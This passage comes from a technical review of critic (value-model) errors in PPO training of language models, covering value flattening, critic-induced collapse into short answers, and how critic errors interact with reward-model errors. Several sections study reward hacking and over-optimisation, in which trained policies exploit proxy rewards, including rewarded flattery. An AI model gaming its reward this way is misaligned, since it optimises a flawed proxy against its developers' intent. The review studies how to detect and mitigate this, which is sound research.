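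With the larger model on MATH, PPO's critic often gave high values to states from which the policy nearly always failed, and low values to states from which it nearly always succeeded. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the ground truth started low and rose to only about 65 per cent. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest value. For most of training, its accuracy stayed near the 20 per cent expected from random choice. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally indicate a well-trained critic.

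The errors also grew towards the end of the response. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic can rely on memorisation for the opening steps, which resemble the training data, but not for later steps, which are too varied.

VinePPO replaces the critic with Monte Carlo values during training. For each reasoning step in a response, the policy writes nine extra continuations, and the step's advantage is the Monte Carlo value after the step minus the value before it. This relies fully on bootstrapping, but it adds no bias to the policy gradient because the sampling errors average to zero in every state, which a critic's errors are not guaranteed to do. Between 70 and 90 per cent of VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the ground truth. Most of these were probably for states where success was almost certain or almost impossible, since the closest that an average of nine samples can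 get to a true value of 0.5 is 4/9 or 5/9, both more than 0.05 away.

The extra continuations made each update up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two thirds for the large one, then exceeded it. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the critic's errors were limiting PPO's performance. The comparison does not show whether bias or noise was responsible, because Monte Carlo values change both.

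Making the critic larger does not seem to help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, so that the true values would not change. They then trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on it, with ten random seeds at each size. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds. Critics must therefore be inaccurate partly for reasons other than a changing policy.

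Shan and colleagues also compared an ordinary critic with one that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. Each critic had to pick the best of several candidate continuations:

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

One proposed explanation for critics' inaccuracy is that an ordinary critic does too little computation. It predicts a value in one pass through the network, but judging a half-finished solution may require working through the rest of it. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of shallow, highly parallel computations. Theorists have constructed environments whose value functions are P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and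 most expect such problems to lie outside TC⁰. This is a worst-case argument, so it does not show that the values of ordinary mathematical solutions are that hard to compute. The finding that size made no difference is consistent with the explanation.

Mathematical ability alone does not make a model an accurate critic. When prompted to estimate a policy's success rate from a partial solution, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 had little information about the policy.

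Training with the better critic produced a somewhat better policy, but took about 2.1 times as much compute as standard PPO. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9 per cent with the reasoning critic, 50.4 with an ordinary critic and 50.2 with GRPO, which uses no critic. The ordinary critic sped up learning early in training, but its final accuracy was barely higher than GRPO's.

### Missing the step that went wrong

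In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how values change within a single response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on mathematics problems, took 64 responses, and estimated the true value at 19 points in each response by sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. These Monte Carlo estimates often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's predictions hardly moved. As training went on, the critic became better at separating successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response, which Li and colleagues call value flattening.

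In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The claim lowered the policy's chance of success by 0.992, but the flat PPO critic raised its prediction by 0.036. Across 64 prompts with eight responses each, the critic got the direction of change right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

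Noise in the test could explain part of this poor score. With 128 continuations at each point, the standard error of an estimated change can reach 0.06, so the measured direction of a small change is partly random. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated a version of the test with a frozen policy and counted only changes larger than their estimated noise. An ordinary critic's score rose from 50.5 to 51.2 per cent, so noise explains little of the failure.

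Li and colleagues trace the flattening partly to the critic's loss. When the only reward comes at the end and the critic learns from complete returns, every token in a response has the same target, R. Let vₜ be the prediction at token t and v̄ the average prediction over the response's T tokens. The squared loss then splits exactly into two terms:

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

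The first term compares the average prediction with the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so predictions that change during the response add to the loss. The Fibonacci list that goes wrong at the seventh number is an example, with each number treated as one step. If the policy never errs before that point, an accurate critic predicts 0.6 in the seven states up to the mistake and 0 in the three after it. Its loss is 0.252, of which 0.176 comes from the first term and 0.076 from the second. A critic that predicts 0.42 throughout has the same average but no variance, so its loss is only 0.176.

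The same opening numbers also begin lists that succeed, however, and over many responses the expected squared loss at each state is still lowest at the true value. The variance term alone therefore does not make flat predictions optimal. Something else must keep the critic from learning the true value, such as too little data or difficulty telling similar states apart. Li and colleagues' second cause is one such obstacle, since neighbouring states differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically and training on all of them produces many nearly identical updates.

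Flattening also occurs outside language. In a test on FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, the critic's predictions could be compared with exact values, because the value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it. With the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. A larger grid also gives the critic more to learn from the same training, so the test does not show that the loss causes the flattening.

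Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through, and adds a fourth at 95 per cent for long responses. The critic's mean squared error, after subtracting each response's average, fell by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at the three points. Because SP³O trains the critic at these same points, the figures are weaker evidence of its error in the text between them. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO reached 39.3 and 47.9 per cent on the same two models.

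Three randomly placed points gave 36.6 per cent with the smaller model, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random points cut the number of predictions in the variance term as much as evenly spaced ones, so a smaller variance penalty cannot explain the whole gain. Spacing, or reliable coverage of the end of the response, must matter too. Without the extra point at 95 per cent, the rate of repetitive text rose from 1.1 to 18.3 per cent, even though the policy's reward was the same in both runs.

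These results are surprising in one respect, because Li and colleagues' analysis assumes λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline. They argue that its errors still matter in a finite batch and under PPO's clipping, so a critic can make a considerable difference in practice without biasing the expected update.

Wang and colleagues change the critic's output instead of its training points. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

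log [ P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure) ]

The first probability is how often the policy writes that token in continuations that succeed, and the second is how often it does so in continuations that fail. The new critic outputs a change in value at each token and adds up the changes, so it can lower its prediction after a mistake and keep it low without detecting the mistake again at every later token. Average accuracy rose from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. But with the policy frozen, the new critic got the direction of change right only 52.7 per cent of the time.

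Such a small improvement in tracking seems unlikely to explain all of the 8-point gain. Part of the gain may simply come from the new critic's values always lying between 0 and 1. An ordinary critic can predict values outside that range, which at λ = 1 can give a correct response a negative advantage or a wrong one a positive advantage. When Wang and colleagues gave an ordinary critic the same limits and loss function, it recovered some but not all of the gain.

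### How a critic taught a model to stop reasoning

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance provide the clearest case of a critic causing behaviour that the reward did not favour. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Their verifier scored only the final answer, returning 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was not. They used no KL penalty.

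They began with two common defaults, setting λ to 0.95 for both the policy and the critic and initialising the critic from a reward model. Responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy fell. *VAPO*, from the same company, describes the same collapse, in which the model answered questions directly, without any reasoning.

Starting the critic from a reward model looks sensible, because the two usually share an architecture, but a reward model's scores for unfinished text are untrained. According to Yuan and colleagues, these scores tend to be low, and lower the earlier the text breaks off, because the response is less complete. As a critic, this network predicts values that rise along the response even if the chance of success never changes. Before the final token there is no reward, so

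δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

is positive at most tokens. GAE adds these differences up, and Yuan and colleagues found that the earlier a token came, the more its advantage exceeded the correct value. They conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and therefore wrote shorter responses.

That conclusion is missing a step, because a bias that depended only on a token's position would act as a baseline and cancel. The missing step is that when λ is below 1, a pessimistic critic penalises a token that continues the reasoning more than one that starts the final answer, which favours stopping.

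As an invented example, suppose that the critic underrates all unfinished text by 0.5 and that λ is 0.95. This error lowers the estimated advantage of a token that begins a ten-token answer by about 0.18. It lowers that of a token that leads to another thousand tokens of reasoning by the full 0.5, so it favours answering at once by about 0.3. If the extra reasoning would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.6, it would add only 0.2 to the expected reward, on a scale from −1 to 1. The expected update would therefore favour answering at once, even though this lowers the reward the policy later receives.

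Further training should correct the critic, since the verifier keeps supplying real rewards, but the correction is slow for early tokens. At λ = 0.95, hardly any of the reward reaches the critic's targets for those tokens, so the critic is trained there almost entirely on its own later predictions, which are also too low. The policy may already have stopped producing long reasoning by the time the early predictions are corrected.

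VC-PPO makes two changes. The first is value pretraining: before policy training begins, the frozen policy generates responses and the critic learns from their complete returns. The second, which Yuan and colleagues call decoupled GAE, is to set λ = 1 for the critic alone. With value pretraining, the collapse in length disappeared.

This makes the critic the most likely cause. Value pretraining was enough to stop the collapse, and it does not change the verifier or the length limit. A verifier can also favour short responses indirectly, because a response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer counts as wrong.

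### The least biased setting did worse

The following runs all had a limit of 8,000 tokens. The scores are the percentage of AIME problems solved in a single attempt.

| Method | Policy's λ | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, critic initialised from a reward model | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO, no critic | – | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 0.90 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4 |

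If bias from the critic were the only problem, λ = 1 would be the best setting. Instead it scored 12.5 points below λ = 0.99 and even fell behind GRPO. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to noise. For an accurate critic, the differences δ are uncorrelated, and the variance of the advantage is

Var(Âₜ) = Σ λ^(2l) Var(δₜ₊ₗ), summed over l ≥ 0

If every δ has the same variance, the advantage of the first token in a 5,000-token response has 5,000 times that variance at λ = 1 but only about 50 times at λ = 0.99. Once value pretraining has removed the worst errors, a little bias is worth accepting for such a large reduction in variance. The drop at λ = 0.90 suggests that bias does more harm as the policy relies more heavily on the critic.

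These are single runs on a small set of problems, so the difference between 41.3 and 41.9 means little. The low score at λ = 1 is more informative, and it agrees with VC-PPO's results on programming contests, where λ = 1 was also the worst setting, at 8.4 against 11.4 to 12.8 for the others. This pattern is still not a general rule. When Wang and colleagues set the policy's λ to 0, 0.95 and 1, their improved critic beat ordinary PPO at all three settings, so a better critic can help whether or not the policy bootstraps from it.

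Value pretraining can also go on too long. After 100 steps of policy training, runs scored 20.6 on AIME with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfits after about 100 steps of pretraining. With the length limit raised to 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

*VAPO* combined both of VC-PPO's changes with five others and scored 60 on AIME 2024, where its version of ordinary PPO scored 5. One of the additions was the λ that adapts to response length. The other four do not change the critic:

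- a higher upper limit in PPO's clipping
- equal weight for every token in the batch, so that long responses count for more
- an extra loss that imitates correct responses
- several responses to each prompt instead of one

Removing value pretraining lowered the score the most, to 11, and the model collapsed as it did under ordinary PPO. Without decoupled GAE the score was 33, because the reward again decayed before it reached the early tokens. Removing any one of the four changes that didn't involve the critic lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

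DAPO, a critic-free method that *VAPO* used for comparison, scored 50. *VAPO* scored less than that without the adaptive λ, so a pretrained critic was not enough to beat DAPO. The full system beat DAPO by 10 points, but some of that lead may come from the imitation loss rather than the critic.

### Better training for critics

Several groups have since argued that critics fail because of how developers train them. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) concludes that the critic is not an inherent weakness of reinforcement learning for language models. Its method keeps predictions within the possible range of rewards, trains the critic on complete returns and adapts λ to response length. It matched or beat group-based methods while sampling only one response per prompt.

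*EasyPPO* (2026) notes that some systems drop responses that exceed the length limit from the training of both the policy and the critic, which changes the policy's objective. A critic trained without them presumably learns the value of responses that finish in time, and so overrates text that is likely to run over the limit. *EasyPPO* drops them only from the policy's training.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *S3AC*, training models of up to 397 billion parameters. One of the two obstacles they found to value pretraining is that the initial policy produces few responses that are both long and correct. A critic trained only on that policy's output could learn that long responses usually fail, and this error would again push the policy towards short answers. Shen and colleagues therefore pooled responses from policies of different strengths.

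The second obstacle is the critic's new final layer, whose gradients are at first much larger than those of the rest of the network. Training commonly scales down the whole update when its total size passes a limit, so the final layer's large gradients leave the other layers almost unchanged. Shen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 to 10 and gave the final layer very small initial weights. During the main training, they set the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's so that the critic could keep up with changes in the policy.

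Their method averaged 87.3 across five benchmarks with the 397-billion-parameter model, against 85.1 for a modern version of GRPO. With a 35-billion-parameter model it averaged 80.5 against 76.4, but there it also used the critic to choose training prompts, so better advantage estimates may account for only part of the lead. The critic-free methods that Shen and colleagues tested with one response per prompt improved at first, then declined, while training with the critic remained stable.

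Shen and colleagues compared their critic's prediction for each prompt, made before the model had written anything, with the average reward of later responses, and the two agreed well. Li and colleagues found this kind of judgement largely intact in ordinary critics, which could tell good responses from bad ones but missed the step that went wrong. Shen and colleagues also give examples in which the critic's value rises as the model makes progress within a response, but they do not report how often the value moves in the right direction.

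## When do critic errors add to reward-model errors, and when do they hide them?

Critic errors add to reward-model errors when both models overrate the same responses, and hide them when the critic underrates responses that the reward model overrates. The reward-model errors rarely stay hidden, because the critic keeps training on the reward model's scores and learns to predict them, including the mistakes.

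### The three parts of an advantage

A reward model that fits its preference data well on average can still mislead, because optimisation moves the policy towards the responses that the model overrates most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the spread of such errors through optimisation one of the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF. A critic adds its own error, and the two errors combine in a simple way.

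Let u = R̂ − R* be the reward error of a finished response. Averages add, so a token's advantage under R̂ is its advantage under R* plus the advantage it would have if u were the reward. With γ = 1, the expected GAE estimate is then

E[Âₜ | sₜ, aₜ] = A*(sₜ, aₜ) + Aᵤ(sₜ, aₜ) + C(sₜ, aₜ)

where A* is the advantage under R* and

Aᵤ(sₜ, aₜ) = E[u | sₜ, aₜ] − E[u | sₜ]

C(sₜ, aₜ) = (1−λ) Σ λ^(l−1) E[e(sₜ₊ₗ) | sₜ, aₜ] − e(sₜ), summed over l ≥ 1

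Only differences between tokens matter. A reward model that overrates every response by the same amount has Aᵤ = 0, and the term −e(sₜ) cancels like any other baseline error.

Let σᵤ and σ_C be the standard deviations of Aᵤ and C over the tokens the policy might write, and corr the correlation between them. The variance of the total distortion is

σᵤ² + σ_C² + 2 corr σᵤσ_C

The critic's error makes the total error smaller than the reward model's error alone only if the correlation between the two errors is below −σ_C/(2σᵤ), where σ_C and σᵤ are the standard deviations of the critic's and the reward model's errors. If the two errors are equally large, the correlation has to be below −0.5. If the critic's error is more than twice as large, no correlation is negative enough. Uncorrelated critic errors always make the total larger.

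### When two errors give the right answer

Suppose the policy has to choose between two tokens, a and b, each followed by one more token and then the reward. The response with a has a true reward of 1 and a score of 0.8. The response with b has a true reward of 0 and a score of 0.9, so the reward model prefers the wrong one. The critic predicts 0.8 for the state after a, which is the correct value under R̂, but only 0.4 for the state after b. Leaving out the baseline, the estimates are

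a: 0.8(1−λ) + 0.8λ = 0.8

b: 0.4(1−λ) + 0.9λ = 0.4 + 0.5λ

Training favours a when λ is below 0.8 and b when it is above. If the policy writes each token half the time, the three parts are as follows, with the baseline error left out:

| Token | True advantage | Reward error | Critic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.55 | 0.25(1−λ) | 0.2 − 0.25λ |
| b | −0.5 | 0.55 | −0.25(1−λ) | −0.2 + 0.25λ |

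The reward error slightly outweighs the true advantage, and the critic error can offset enough of it to reverse that. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the critic error's effect is too weak to do so here, but it could be strong enough in a longer response. If the critic makes the same mistaken prediction at m states in a row before the reward arrives, λ^m replaces λ, and 0.95^m falls below 0.8 once m reaches 5.

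This protection lasts only until the critic has learned enough of b's score. Each time the policy samples b, the critic receives a target of 0.9. If each update moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way to that target, training starts to favour b after 16 samples of b at λ = 0, and after nine at λ = 0.5. The policy samples b less often while training favours a, which slows the critic's learning. But if training runs long enough, it still switches to favouring b, and the policy then moves towards b even though b has no true value.

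If the critic instead predicts 1.2 for the state after b, the estimate for b becomes 1.2 − 0.3λ, and training favours b at every λ. The reward model alone already favours b by 0.1, but at λ = 0 the critic raises that margin to 0.4, so the policy would probably reach the exploit sooner.

If rewards can't exceed 1, a critic limited to the same range can't predict 1.2. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* tested this limit with rewards of 0 or 1, using a variant of PPO's objective. With an unrestricted critic, training was stable at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.99, where the critic predicted values outside the range. Restricting its predictions made training stable at λ = 0.99 too. In the example, the restriction would cap the margin at 0.2, which is still twice the reward model's own.

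A critic can also mislead the policy when the reward model ranks the responses correctly. Suppose the reward model scores *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.3, while the critic predicts 0.4 after *a* and 0.7 after *b*. The estimates are 0.4 + 0.5λ for *a* and 0.7 − 0.4λ for *b*, so training favours *b* whenever λ is below a third. At λ = 0.95, training still favours *b* if the mistaken predictions persist for 22 states or more. The collapse into short answers that Yuan and colleagues described was probably an example of this.

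In this last example, the critic corrects its overestimate of b faster than its underestimate of a. As the policy shifts to b, the critic is trained on b's real score often and soon lowers its prediction. It is trained on a's score less and less, so its prediction for a can stay too low for much longer.

### Filtering noise and filtering bias

Some critic errors weaken the reward model's mistakes without helping the policy choose. The value flattening that Li and colleagues found is an example. In the extreme case the critic predicts the same value c at every state, and the advantage of a token with m states between it and the reward is

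Âₜ = λ^m (R̂ − c)

This shrinks the true advantage and the reward error by the same factor. The policy learns the early tokens more slowly, but it still learns the wrong ones if the reward model scores them higher. The critic's error protects the policy only if it shrinks the reward error more than the true advantage.

A critic can plausibly hide some reward-model errors when they are random. If a reward model's scores for similar responses scatter around the right value, a critic trained on many of them predicts close to their average, and bootstrapping from the critic removes part of the scatter. But averaging does not remove a consistent bias, so the critic learns it.

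In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) tried to build a critic that filters out both kinds of error. They limited how much information about the text the critic could use, and added losses meant to keep its attention on meaningful words. They then trained dialogue models on a noisy reward model and evaluated them with GPT-4o playing the user. Their method's final average score was 83.8 per cent, compared with 40.1 for PPO and 36.2 for GRPO. Response length stayed steady under their method but grew much more under the other two.

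*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same team, casts doubt on the size of that advantage. On the same dialogue dataset, again with a noisy reward model, ordinary PPO scored 85.2 per cent and GRPO 28.8. PPO's collapse in the earlier paper therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. The model scored 86.3 per cent before any reinforcement learning, and the best method in the later paper reached only 86.8, so the critics there did more to prevent damage than to improve the model.

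### A critic that is pessimistic on purpose

An accidental underestimate disappears as the critic learns. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that deliberately builds a permanent underestimate into the critic's training target. The method, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), lowers the value of text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, because the reward model's scores are least reliable there.

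To recognise such text, BSPO uses β(a | s), the probability that the token a follows the text s in the reward model's training data. A second output on the reward model estimates β. A token is "supported" if β is above zero, or in practice above a small threshold such as 0.0001. BSPO then replaces the usual rule for updating action values, the Bellman operator, with

T_β Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, a′)] if β(a | s) > 0

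T_β Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise

where Q_min is at or below the lowest return possible. A supported token gets the ordinary target, which is its reward plus the expected value of what follows. An unsupported token gets the worst value whatever its score turns out to be.

Dai and colleagues prove that applying this operator repeatedly converges to a single set of values, and that improving a policy with these values leads to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They describe the method as leaving the values of supported tokens unchanged, but their theorem guarantees this only once the policy has stopped producing unsupported tokens. Before that, a supported token can also lose value because an unsupported one may follow it.

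They first checked whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They collected responses from PPO training, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and compared the reward model's preference with that of a gold model. The reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.91 per cent of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and in 58.10 per cent otherwise. The corresponding figures were 71.56 and 62.25 per cent in a second run, and 74.81 and 59.01 per cent in a third. The share of responses with unsupported tokens rose as PPO training continued.

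The main experiment followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 preference pairs, and proxy models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters learned from those labels. Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with BSPO and with five alternatives:

- PPO with no KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- PPO with a constraint that holds the proxy reward near a chosen level
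- PPO on the lowest score from an ensemble of four reward models
- PPO on the ensemble's average score minus a penalty for disagreement

With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training for all three proxies and ended higher than with any other method. Most of the alternatives over-optimised. Ensembles helped less than one might hope, probably because their members can overrate the same unfamiliar responses. The KL penalty discourages all movement away from the initial model, even towards responses the reward model scores reliably. BSPO's gold score kept rising at distances from the initial model where the scores of runs with KL penalties of different strengths had already begun to fall.

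A gold model is more consistent than people are, so Dai and colleagues also ran a test with a reward model trained on the original preference data and GPT-4o as the judge. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, on which the initial model had 1178:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| PPO on the lowest ensemble score | 1202 | 1195 |
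| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

The proxy reward rose under all three methods. The final BSPO model won 62 per cent of comparisons with the initial one, which is a moderate gain, but the judge was GPT-4o, which only approximates human judgement.

Like any critic error, BSPO's pessimism affects the expected update only when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.95, a prediction of −15 (the value Dai and colleagues used) for a state whose true value is about 0 lowers the advantage of the token leading to it by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. Subtracting a penalty from the reward would affect the expected update at any λ.

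The method also doesn't correct reward errors on familiar text. If flattery is rewarded in the preference data, flattering tokens are supported and keep their inflated values. If a prompt is unlike any in the reward model's data, the reward model may be unable to score any response to it reliably. The method also penalizes a good response in an unusual style as much as an exploit.

Pessimism can do more harm than good when it is applied even where the reward model is reliable. In *DVPO*, Zhu and colleagues included a critic that learns from worst-case targets everywhere. After training on science questions, the policy trained with this critic averaged 36.2 per cent across science and mathematics tests, compared with 37.3 for ordinary PPO. They attribute this to the critic's values crowding near the lower end of the range, which gave the policy little signal for choosing between promising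 responses.

### Do very high rewards damage the critic?

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that a policy's exploitation of reward-model errors can also cause critic errors. In their account, when the policy finds responses with extreme scores, the returns vary more, which makes the critic's squared-error loss harder to minimise. The critic's errors then make the advantages unstable.

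Their remedy, preference as reward (PAR), passes the score r through a logistic function after subtracting the score of a reference response, r_ref:

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref)

The result is the reward model's probability that the policy's response is better than the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest where the two responses score about equally, and levels off when the policy's score is already high. By default, Fu and colleagues average it over ten reference responses, though using just one worked about as well.

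A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO on raw scores won 0.1 per cent of comparisons with the model it started from, while one trained with PAR won 70.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 judged the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to general instructions and adjusts for their length. The critic's loss was also smaller and steadier with PAR.

The lower loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because shrinking all rewards also shrinks the squared error, even if the critic predicts no better relative to the spread of returns. Fu and colleagues also prove that PAR keeps the variance of returns below 1/(1−γ)², but with their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, which is far too loose to explain any stability.

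Two other remedies in the same comparison suggest that the critic is not the whole explanation. One divided rewards by their running standard deviation, and the other clipped them to within one standard deviation of the running mean. Both should have kept returns small enough for the critic to handle, yet the models trained with them won almost no comparisons. Averaging the weights of five reward models, which changes the scores without bounding them, gave a win rate of 60.7 per cent. PAR probably works partly by acting directly on the reward error. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judge's once they passed about 0.8, and PAR gives the policy little extra reward beyond that point.

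A better test of the hypothesis is to remove the critic. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on another preference dataset with PPO, with GRPO, and with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which has a critic but no clipping. In these results from training on raw scores, hacking means that the proxy reward rose without a matching gain in win rate, and collapse means that both fell sharply:

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
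|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking | Hacking, then collapse | Slight hacking late on |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse | Hacking, then collapse | Slight hacking late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Neither | Hacking |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Reward error alone can explain hacking, since the policy is increasing the reward it is trained on. It doesn't readily explain collapse, in which the policy also scores poorly on the reward model. Collapse occurred in four of the eight runs with a critic and none of the four without one, which is consistent with critic error contributing to it. For Gemma2-9B, PPO and GRPO had the same policy learning rate, but only PPO's win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented the collapses.

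The hypothesis doesn't account for hacking in GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as its proxy reward rose, and with PAR it still fell to about 0.62. A2C, which has a critic, showed no clear hacking on the same model. GRPO also differs from the other methods in dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, which already limits the effect of extreme scores. High rewards may well damage critics, but comparing the critics' predictions with Monte Carlo values before and during a collapse would test this more directly.

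### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The size of a reward error says little about its effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by whether they slow or speed the rise of the true reward. They study a simplified policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no critic. When the possible responses share no features, the logit of response y changes at the rate

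π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where r(y) is its score and r̄ the policy's current average score. A response therefore gains from being likely as well as from scoring above average.

Unless the response really is the best one, an error is benign if it leaves the response's score below the policy's initial average, because the response loses probability however large the error is. An error on a very improbable response is also benign, but only for a limited time. The proof requires the response's initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so an exploit that is harmless in a short run can matter in a longer one.

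An error is harmful if it makes a bad response outscore the best one, which is the familiar route to reward hacking. It can also be harmful if it gives a bad response a middling score. If that response starts out much more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrates on it and can stay there for a very long time.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. In one experiment by Shang and colleagues, the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the policy starts at 1 per cent for the best response and 30 per cent for the mediocre one (these probabilities are invented). The average reward is then −0.44, so the push on the best response is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the push on the mediocre one is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as strong. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, its push becomes slightly negative, and only the best response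 gains probability. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

Bootstrapping can move a reward error from one category to another, because the policy then responds to a mixture of the score and the critic's predictions. In the worked example at λ = 0, the reward model's mistake about b is benign before the critic has learned b's score, because the critic's estimate for b is 0.4, below the average of 0.6. Once the critic has learned the score, its estimate is 0.9, above the average of 0.85, and the mistake is harmful. A critic that overrates a likely but mediocre response can also cause a stall that the reward model alone would not.

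The categories have had modest success in practice. Shang and colleagues changed the usual accuracy measure for reward models to ignore a wrong ranking when the worse response scores below the policy's average. They then trained four language models with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

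### Telling the two errors apart

The critic's fit can't show whether the reward is sound, because every measure of fit compares the critic with R̂. A flaw in the reward can even improve the fit. Suppose R* has a variance of 1 and the critic can predict half of it, for an explained variance of 0.5. The reward model then adds an unrelated bonus, also with a variance of 1, for a stock phrase that the policy writes in its first sentence. Half of the variance in the reward now has nothing to do with quality, but the critic can predict the bonus perfectly after that sentence. Only 0.5 of the total variance of 2 remains unexplained, so explained variance rises to 0.75.

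Researchers can use Monte Carlo values to measure the critic's error without knowing R*. To find the part of the error that affects the policy, they must measure it after several different next tokens from the same state. With 256 continuations per token and scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.1, like the one in the worked example, is barely detectable.

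An independent measure of R*, applied to the same continuations, isolates the reward error. The difference between its averages gives the true advantage, and subtracting that from the corresponding difference under R̂ gives the reward error. People are the best source of such a measure and the most expensive. A judging model is cheaper but may share the reward model's faults. When Fu and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, on 200 comparisons, two of the authors each agreed with it about 75 per cent of the time and with each other 78 per cent of the time.

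Researchers can also repeat the training at λ = 1, which removes the critic's bias from the expected update. If the bad behaviour returns, the critic's bias was not necessary for it, and the reward is the most likely cause. If it doesn't, the critic may have caused it, but the extra noise at λ = 1 may also have kept the policy from learning the exploit. Comparing the runs at equal R̂ instead of equal numbers of steps reduces this problem, and larger batches reduce the noise.

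Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved the policy's reward. At the first token of an 8,192-token response, this change cuts the weight of the final reward from 1 to 0.4. Many earlier studies compared λ = 1 only with much lower values, which give the final reward almost no weight at early tokens. A better result at λ = 1 than at 0.95 may therefore mean that 0.95 was too low, and a worse result at λ = 1 doesn't show that the critic was accurate.

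A reward error is hardest to detect when the critic hides it, because R* rises and nothing seems wrong. Monte Carlo values would reveal the critic's mistake, and the natural response would be to train the critic better. In the worked example, that repair turns the policy towards b, so R* should be measured again after the critic is improved.

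## What happens when actions are chosen to maximise the critic's own score?

Choosing actions by the critic's score favours the actions that the critic overrates, even if its errors average to zero. This overestimation usually grows with the number of candidate actions, and it spreads from state to state when the critic is trained on its own highest predictions. PPO is less exposed because it samples each token from the policy and uses the critic only to decide how strongly to reinforce that token.

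A PPO critic gives one value to each state, but most of the methods in this section need a score for every action, Q(s, a), or for every candidate next step. An error that varies between actions in the same state can directly change which one the agent takes, while an error shared by all of them still doesn't affect the choice.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

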